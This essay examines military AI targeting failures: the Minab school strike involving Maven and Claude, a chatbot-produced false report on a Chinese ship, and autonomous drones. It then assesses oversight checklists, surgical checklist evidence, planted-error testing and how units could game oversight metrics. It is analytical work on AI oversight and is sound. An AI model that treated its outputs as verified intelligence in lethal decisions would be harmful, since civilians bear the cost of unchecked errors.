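Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of them said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. Central Command did not answer its request for comment.

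If the sources are right, the technical measure worked, since the warnings described the problem correctly and reached people with the power to stop the strike. But those people could proceed without new evidence. Software that blocked approval until someone had checked a recent image would have made this harder. The rules did not prevent it either, because under American doctrine, vetting of targets by intelligence agencies is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command skipped it.

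AI's part in the strike is the hardest to establish. The Washington Post reported that Maven, the targeting software made by Palantir, suggested targets for the campaign, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates. Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to process information. But a former official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list for years. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile target lists. Küsters and Conradie nevertheless wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had picked out the school. The reporting did not justify that confidence, and one of the two articles they cite is headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing".

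In October, Bloomberg reported that the military's unpublished investigation found overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Overreliance could mean that staff assumed Maven had checked the data behind its recommendations, or that Maven helped them assemble a target list too long to check before the war began. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. On either reading, AI would have helped turn the false database entry into a strike, though it would not have created the entry.

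Palantir declined to comment to the Post in March. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), it has since said that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir changed Maven after the strike so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. The change suggests that the earlier version checked less, but it is not an admission of fault, because a company can add a check that its customer should have made.

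Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The investigating officer had submitted a report to Central Command in April. Crust News, relaying Bloomberg, reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to hold it at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the UN report was not credible.

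The military was also slow to use what it had learned. Two early stages of damage assessment were complete within a week, but by early July Central Command had not requested the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what the service members involved had told investigators, although commanders still launching strikes could have used those accounts to avoid another mistake.

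One policy safeguard was a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Hegseth cut it back dramatically before the war, soon after taking office, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). It is unknown whether the full office would have caught the error.

### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

People also caught an AI error in time during the war in Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation, describes a report that circulated across the American military in spring 2026 and falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

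Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes an incident that one source said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The military launched aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

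A procedural measure worked here, because someone went back to the evidence behind the report. CNN did not report why. They may have been following a required step or, much less reassuringly, acting on one person's doubt. The military has no single standard for verifying information that AI produces, so another command might not have checked. A boarding also takes time to prepare. If the same report had led to a missile strike, officials might have had less time to find the error.

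Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That seems to fit the analyst, but it may not fit the officers who read the report. Its familiar format could have hidden that a machine had done the analysis, so they may simply have trusted a colleague. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts failed to question their sources long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. Labeling the parts of a report that came from a chatbot would at least show readers what to check.

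All of this comes from CNN's four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report.

### Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

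In 2024, a Ukrainian swarm of ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

People evidently controlled where the drones attacked. If the quotation is accurate, the drones did little to distinguish between targets once there, so protection for anyone who was not a lawful target depended almost entirely on the choice of area. The launch crew would have had to rule out beforehand the presence of soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Nobody has published what the crew knew about the field or who approved the attack.

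Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks these were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. Whether they were depends partly on disputed reports about the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020. A manufacturer also has a commercial reason to make its weapon sound effective. Ars Technica described the attack as a one-time test, so it does not show that Ukraine routinely uses drones this way.

More physical evidence exists about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it flew without a link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

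The drone crashed on its way to the tanks, and apparently had not mistaken the civilians for its target. Without a link to the drone, nobody could steer it away. A limit on target type does not protect against such a crash. The operators could have reduced the danger only before launch, by choosing another target or a route away from people.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible under laws that require intent. Others say that whoever launches an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the precautions taken beforehand. The second view seems more convincing for the petrol station, since people chose a place where civilians were likely to be. It is harder to apply when a weapon fails in a way its operators could not have expected.

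### Grave errors without AI

People also attack the wrong targets without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recounts leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers using high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

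Ramos had several sources, trained soldiers and the authority to refuse. The sources may have been less independent than they looked, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see movement as hostile. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

An older error resembles Minab even more closely. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. American forces bombed the embassy and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

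Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike because it can take in far more information than analysts can. An internet search would have found the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This check would be inexpensive and probably useful. But a surveillance tool had already detected the changes at Minab, and the platform reportedly warned that the intelligence was old. Another alert would have helped only if commanders had acted on it.

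AI can lower the error rate and still increase the total number of mistakes if analysts use it to choose more targets. If analysts working alone choose 100 targets and get 3% wrong, while analysts with AI choose 1,000 and get 1% wrong, the number of wrong targets rises from 3 to 10. Albergotti acknowledges that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. Küsters and Conradie go further, saying there is no evidence that AI-enabled targeting is reducing civilian casualties in practice. They are right to ask for evidence of fewer deaths and not only of better recognition, though a fair comparison would also require knowing how many people the same war would have killed without AI.

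Ramos supports using AI to inform a soldier's decision but opposes letting it decide in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians and someone at a window may be holding a rifle or hanging out washing. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean. The Patriot cases are a reason for caution even there, because the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

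### Why the cases give no error rates

Safeguard failures that kill people are far more likely to become public than checks that prevent deaths. If an analyst had opened a recent image of Minab and removed the school from the target list, there would have been no strike to investigate and probably no news story. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, and may have removed dozens of schools or none. The case of the Chinese ship is a successful check that did become public, but only because it came close to a crisis and people talked.

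The number of operations is often uncertain too. Foreign Policy in Focus reports 13,500 American strikes in Iran and says that Maven supported almost all of them. People outside the military cannot calculate Maven's error rate from that total and the strike on the Minab school, because they do not know how many of the other strikes hit the wrong target or how much Maven contributed to each.

The Patriot's error rate in the 2003 war depends on what its two mistaken shootdowns are compared with. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine enemy missiles that Patriots engaged. The mistaken shootdowns equal about 0.005% of the sorties, but they are 2 of the 11 objects that Patriots fired at in those engagements, or about 18%. The second figure is a better guide to how far to trust a Patriot crew's decision to fire, although 11 engagements are too few for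 a precise estimate.

Official investigations do not solve these problems, because the forces involved largely control what investigators examine and publish. A retired service member told researchers writing in Just Security that the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry". Anonymous sources can disclose what the forces withhold, but they may have their own reasons to blame a rival agency, a commander or the software.

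The single well-documented case of Minab is enough to show that legal review and senior approval do not reliably catch false targets. To learn how often they do, a force would have to count the targets its reviewers examined, the ones they rejected, and the errors that others found later, including errors among targets it never struck.

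## Do lists of practices change decisions or only give assurance?

A list of practices can influence a strike by removing options before an officer sees them, changing what the officer knows, requiring a step before approval, or attaching consequences to skipping that step. A list that does none of these can still produce assurance, meaning documented grounds for believing that a system and its users meet stated requirements.

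### From the list to the decision

Removing options is the most dependable of the four because it works even when the officer is tired. If officials decide before development that the launcher-finding tool must never propose targets inside a town, and engineers build it that way, no officer can approve such a proposal by mistake. But this protection depends on the planners' foresight and data. A rule against attacking schools could not protect the school in Minab while the target database listed the building as military.

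Changing what an officer knows involves more people. Suppose engineers learn that the tool confuses fuel trucks with launchers. Someone has to write this down, and the officer has to read it, remember it when a doubtful vehicle appears, and have time to act on it. If each step happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would affect only about 41% of the decisions it was meant for (0.8⁴). Most entries in the AutoPractices toolkit depend on changing what an officer knows. The Center for War Studies at least recognises the difficulty, since it asks developers to ensure that people read and understand the records of a system's limits.

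The effect of a required step depends on what happens when it can't be completed. If the software will not release a target until the officer names a second source, a missing source stops the strike, but if the officer can type "not available" and carry on, the step only records the gap. A required step can also be wrong for the situation. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's report of an American missile launch to be false and decided not to alert his superiors. An auditor who checked only whether Petrov had reported the warning would have counted his decision as a failure.

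Penalties and inspections discourage officers from skipping a step, but officers weigh the risk of punishment against the consequences of delay. If a commander counts destroyed launchers every evening but inspects the source entries only twice a year, officers will probably hurry. If inspectors look only at the form, the easiest way for officers to avoid trouble is just to fill it in.

### Why sceptics distrust human oversight

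In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and related documents on how people should oversee algorithms in civilian government, including courts and child welfare services. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe to use.

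An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click a button. The policies that ask for meaningful input try to prevent this, but Green found that none defined the term precisely. A targeting rule that requires only "human approval" has the same loophole, because nominal approval would satisfy it.

Green also objects to the reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Agencies can exploit this inconsistency by praising an algorithm for outperforming people and then, when critics object, calling it a mere second opinion. A military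 could do the same with a targeting tool, crediting the software for its speed and blaming the officer for a bad strike.

The blame can fall on people who had little control over the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use. In a targeting cell, the log would record which officer approved a wrong target but might not record who decided that the cell should clear 1,000 recommendations a day.

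Green's claim about human ability is too strong for targeting. In the experiments described earlier, people caught some machine errors, and they did better when they could check the evidence. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Green's advice to fix or drop any algorithm that needs frequent overrides suits a risk score better than a search tool. A recogniser whose alerts are mostly wrong can still be useful if it narrows 10,000 objects to 590 and someone checks each one properly. The argument about blame is harder to answer because, as Green notes, it would apply even if human oversight worked. Leaders could still use the overseer to avoid answering for their own choices.

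Bode and Watts (2021) make a related argument about air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control*. According to Bode's summary, they drew on a catalogue of 28 systems and concluded that decades of developing, testing and using automated features had gradually reduced human control in specific situations, although people remained present throughout. Bode later found a similar pattern in loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries operate. Most manufacturers describe these weapons as having a human in or on the loop, though many also hint that the weapons could attack without one. Most of these weapons would pass a checklist that required only a human in the loop.

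This evidence shows that people can keep a formal role in decisions while their actual control shrinks. Some of these reductions may not have made matters worse, since a ship's crew may be safer with an automatic gun than with a slow human decision. The danger for a list of practices is that each new system can lower the standard for the next. For example, reviewers who accepted ten seconds per decision for one system may see eight as a small change.

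The toolkit's writers share some of these worries. The Center for War Studies warns that testers may simply follow a checklist of legal and ethical frameworks "instrumentalised in support of delivery". It also states that "documentation itself does not mitigate risks" and that the effect depends on whether an organisation's culture rewards honest feedback.

### What early choices and assurance can do

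Supporters of such lists can reply that the sceptics focus on a point too late in the process, after designers have fixed the officer's options. The Center for War Studies argues that early decisions limit even commanders and senior leaders, who may believe they have more agency than they do. On this view, an entry about design requirements may help the officer more than a reminder to stay alert.

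Assurance can also change decisions by stopping a purchase or a deployment. The Center says that testing should leave open the choice not to deploy a system. Suppose a test finds that a careful unit using the launcher-finding tool would approve 55 wrong targets for every 10,000 objects. An official who refuses to field the tool prevents all 55 errors without relying on any officer's attention. Refusing also gives up the 85 real launchers the unit would have found with the tool, but the official can weigh the two numbers calmly and ask for a better tool.

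Green's own remedy, called institutional oversight, depends on this kind of assurance. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The agency could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed public review. Green therefore objects mainly to paperwork that assumes human oversight works and leaves nobody able to reject the algorithm.

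A military version would need changes, since a force cannot publish every weakness of a targeting tool. Legislators or inspectors with security clearance could review the evidence instead. They would need the power to reject systems, and the public would need some sign that they use it, such as a yearly count of systems rejected or sent back.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery provides the best-studied test of a practice list. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity, the procedure and any allergies.

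*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported results from eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Many hospitals soon adopted the checklist, and Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals.

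| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| Cases after the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the large fall in deaths during the study. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

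In Ontario, neither fall was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A modest benefit is quite possible, but a reduction of nearly half, like the one in the eight hospitals, is very unlikely.

In Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), researchers from both studies argued over the difference between their results. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who defended the checklist, objected that the Ontario study measured the checklist's effects too soon and included many minor outpatient operations, in which few patients die. Those objections explain only part of the gap. The fall in deaths among Ontario's inpatients, from 1.71% to 1.58%, was also not statistically significant, and Urbach's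 team found similar results over longer and shorter periods.

### Why adoption and use differ

By their own count, Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The province had not required formal team training. Urbach and colleagues acknowledged that poor use of the checklist might explain the lack of effect.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada. Most said teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it was not. Surgeons were absent or did not listen, some nurses felt too intimidated to speak up, and hospitals had changed the list so much that some teams no longer stopped to talk. One surgeon said nurses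 were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Only about 6% of those invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of how false records arise than of how common they are.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the patients' records. The records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist's items, but the video showed 47%. The video figure includes only items that someone said aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some of the missing checks silently. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, which may have made them more careful.

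Pressure from managers can get staff to fill in a checklist more completely without necessarily getting them to check more carefully. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* describes a Croatian hospital where a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit raised the completeness of the forms from 78.3% to 94.7%. The researchers assessed the forms, so staff might have been checking more carefully or just ticking more boxes.

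Results look better where hospitals gave teams more help. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports an associated 36.6% fall in surgical deaths, while Haynes and Gawande put it at 39%. Non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but did not fall significantly across the whole state.

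Urbach and Dimick think selection explains much of this. Hospitals that finish a demanding programme may be the ones that were going to improve anyway. A Dutch study has a similar problem. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist, but a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish a form. Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect is hard to separate from the training around it. Most plausibly, the checklist helps when it makes a team stop and talk, and does much less when a hospital adopts it only on paper. The evidence is too weak to show how much of the benefit comes from the list.

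### What does not carry over to war

Surgical researchers can find out in almost every case whether a patient was alive after 30 days. A military force may never learn whether a vehicle it destroyed was a launcher, so it cannot simply count bad outcomes before and after adopting a practice. Enemies also build decoys and adapt to the checks that reviewers use, a problem surgeons do not face.

The incentives and workload also differ. A surgical team is trying to help the patient on the table and will probably have to explain a death to the family. The person who dies in a wrong strike is usually a stranger to the unit, and the survivors may have no way to complain. A surgical team treats one patient at a time, while an officer may have hundreds of recommendations waiting. So neither surgical study is a sound basis for predicting how many wrong strikes a targeting checklist would prevent.

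Military staff, like hospital staff, probably also tick off items they haven't done. Time pressure, rank and fear of a manager's questions contributed to this in hospitals, and all three are present in a targeting cell. A force that treated its own completion records as proof of use would repeat Ontario's mistake and be less likely to discover it.

### Testing with planted errors

A force can use a seeded-error test to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes without waiting for a wrong strike. Testers might label old footage of a fuel truck as a "launcher", or show a real launcher with the previous day's coordinates. The reviewers should not know which cases are planted. Testers should run the exercise on a system with no connection to weapons, or block any planted target from going further.

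Suppose testers plant 20 errors among 200 recommendations and the reviewers catch 14, or 70%. The true rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small number. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

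With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the range is about 48% to 85%. A commander who required reviewers to catch 90% of errors would have good reason to fail this unit. A commander who required 80% could not tell whether the unit met the standard, and it might be catching only half. If the reviewers caught 140 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%, which would rule out 80% too.

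The real uncertainty would be wider if only two analysts gave all 20 answers. Testers should also report how many of the other 180 recommendations the reviewers judged correctly, because a unit that rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 errors.

### Refusals, reversals and time

Some useful figures can be collected during ordinary work. The refusal rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. The reversal rate is how often reviewers change their own recorded answer after seeing the software's. Time per decision shows whether reviewers had enough time to do the checks they recorded.

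Refusals are the easiest of these to misread. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight. But American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, which inflated detention rates. A high refusal rate in a targeting cell doesn't necessarily mean good judgement either, as the example of the suspicious reviewer showed. A rate near zero over thousands of recommendations is more informative if the software is known to make mistakes, because reviewers should have caught some of them.

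Every one of these measures becomes less reliable once a unit's reputation depends on it.

| Measure | How a unit could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Learn to spot the planted cases, or reject nearly everything | Use realistic errors, change them often and count right answers too |
| Refusal rate | Reject a few easy or unimportant targets each day | Have outsiders recheck a sample of refusals and approvals |
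| Reversal rate | Look at the software's answer before recording one's own | Hide the software's answer until the reviewer has saved theirs |
| Time per decision | Leave the screen open while doing something else | Record which evidence the reviewer opened |
| Comparison between units | Give the new practice to the best unit or the quietest sector | Choose the units at random |

Combining the measures makes manipulation easier to detect, because a unit that artificially improves one will often make another look odd. If reviewers spend five minutes on each recommendation but hardly ever open the footage, an inspector has a reason to visit. The inspector could compare screen recordings with the log for a few dozen decisions, much as Møller's team compared video with patient records.

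### Comparing units with and without a practice

Even accurate measures don't show what caused a change. A unit might catch more errors after it introduces a second reviewer because the second reviewer helps, because engineers updated the software in the same week, or because the fighting has slowed. A comparison group separates these explanations.

Suppose 12 targeting cells are due to adopt a second reviewer. The force could draw lots so that four start in January, four in March and four in May. In February, testers would give all 12 the same planted errors and compare the first four cells with the other eight. Every cell would eventually get a second reviewer, which makes the trial easier to defend to a commander who believes in the practice. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design.

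Surgical researchers were slow to run randomised studies of the checklist. According to Urbach and Dimick, only one had appeared by 2019, a decade after the eight-hospital results. It used a stepped-wedge design in two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Critics objected that the researchers had left out patients whose teams did not follow the checklist. Excluding those patients shows how well a practice works when people follow it, but a commander needs to know what happens when the force orders it. A military trial should therefore count every cell that received the order, including those that ignored it.

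Commanders could object that a trial withholds protection from some units. This objection is strong for a practice that clearly works, such as a functioning abort command. It is weaker for adding a second reviewer, who might catch more errors or might make the first less careful. A force can also run the trial in exercises, before lives depend on the practice, though the results may look better than they would in combat.

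### What forces publish and record

Little information of this kind has come out of recent wars. The Israeli military has not released review times or refusal counts for Gaza. According to GAO, the Pentagon's responsible-AI office tracked which tasks were finished but not what effect they had. Militaries have a fair reason to hide which decoys their reviewers miss, but they could give exact figures to legislators cleared to see them and publish broad ranges after a delay.

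Defence organisations more often record why they trust a system in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the launcher-finding tool, the main claim might be that officers can use it in open desert without an unacceptable risk of attacking civilians. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the recogniser performs as specified, that the interface shows the evidence, and that officers catch most of the recogniser's errors. Each claim needs its own evidence. An attendance list from a training course would only weakly support the claim about officers. A test in which officers caught 14 of 20 planted errors would be far better evidence, and it would count against the tool if the claim was that they catch 90%.

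An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer can guard against this by asking what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

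A system card is a shorter document that usually describes what a system is for, what data its developers used, how it performed in tests and where people should not use it. The Center for War Studies refers readers to a defence template that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, published in 2025. A buyer who sees only the software's accuracy on a card learns little about the people who will use it. The card for the launcher-finding tool could put the result of the planted-error test beside the accuracy figure, with the date, the software version, the number of reviewers and how long they had been on shift.
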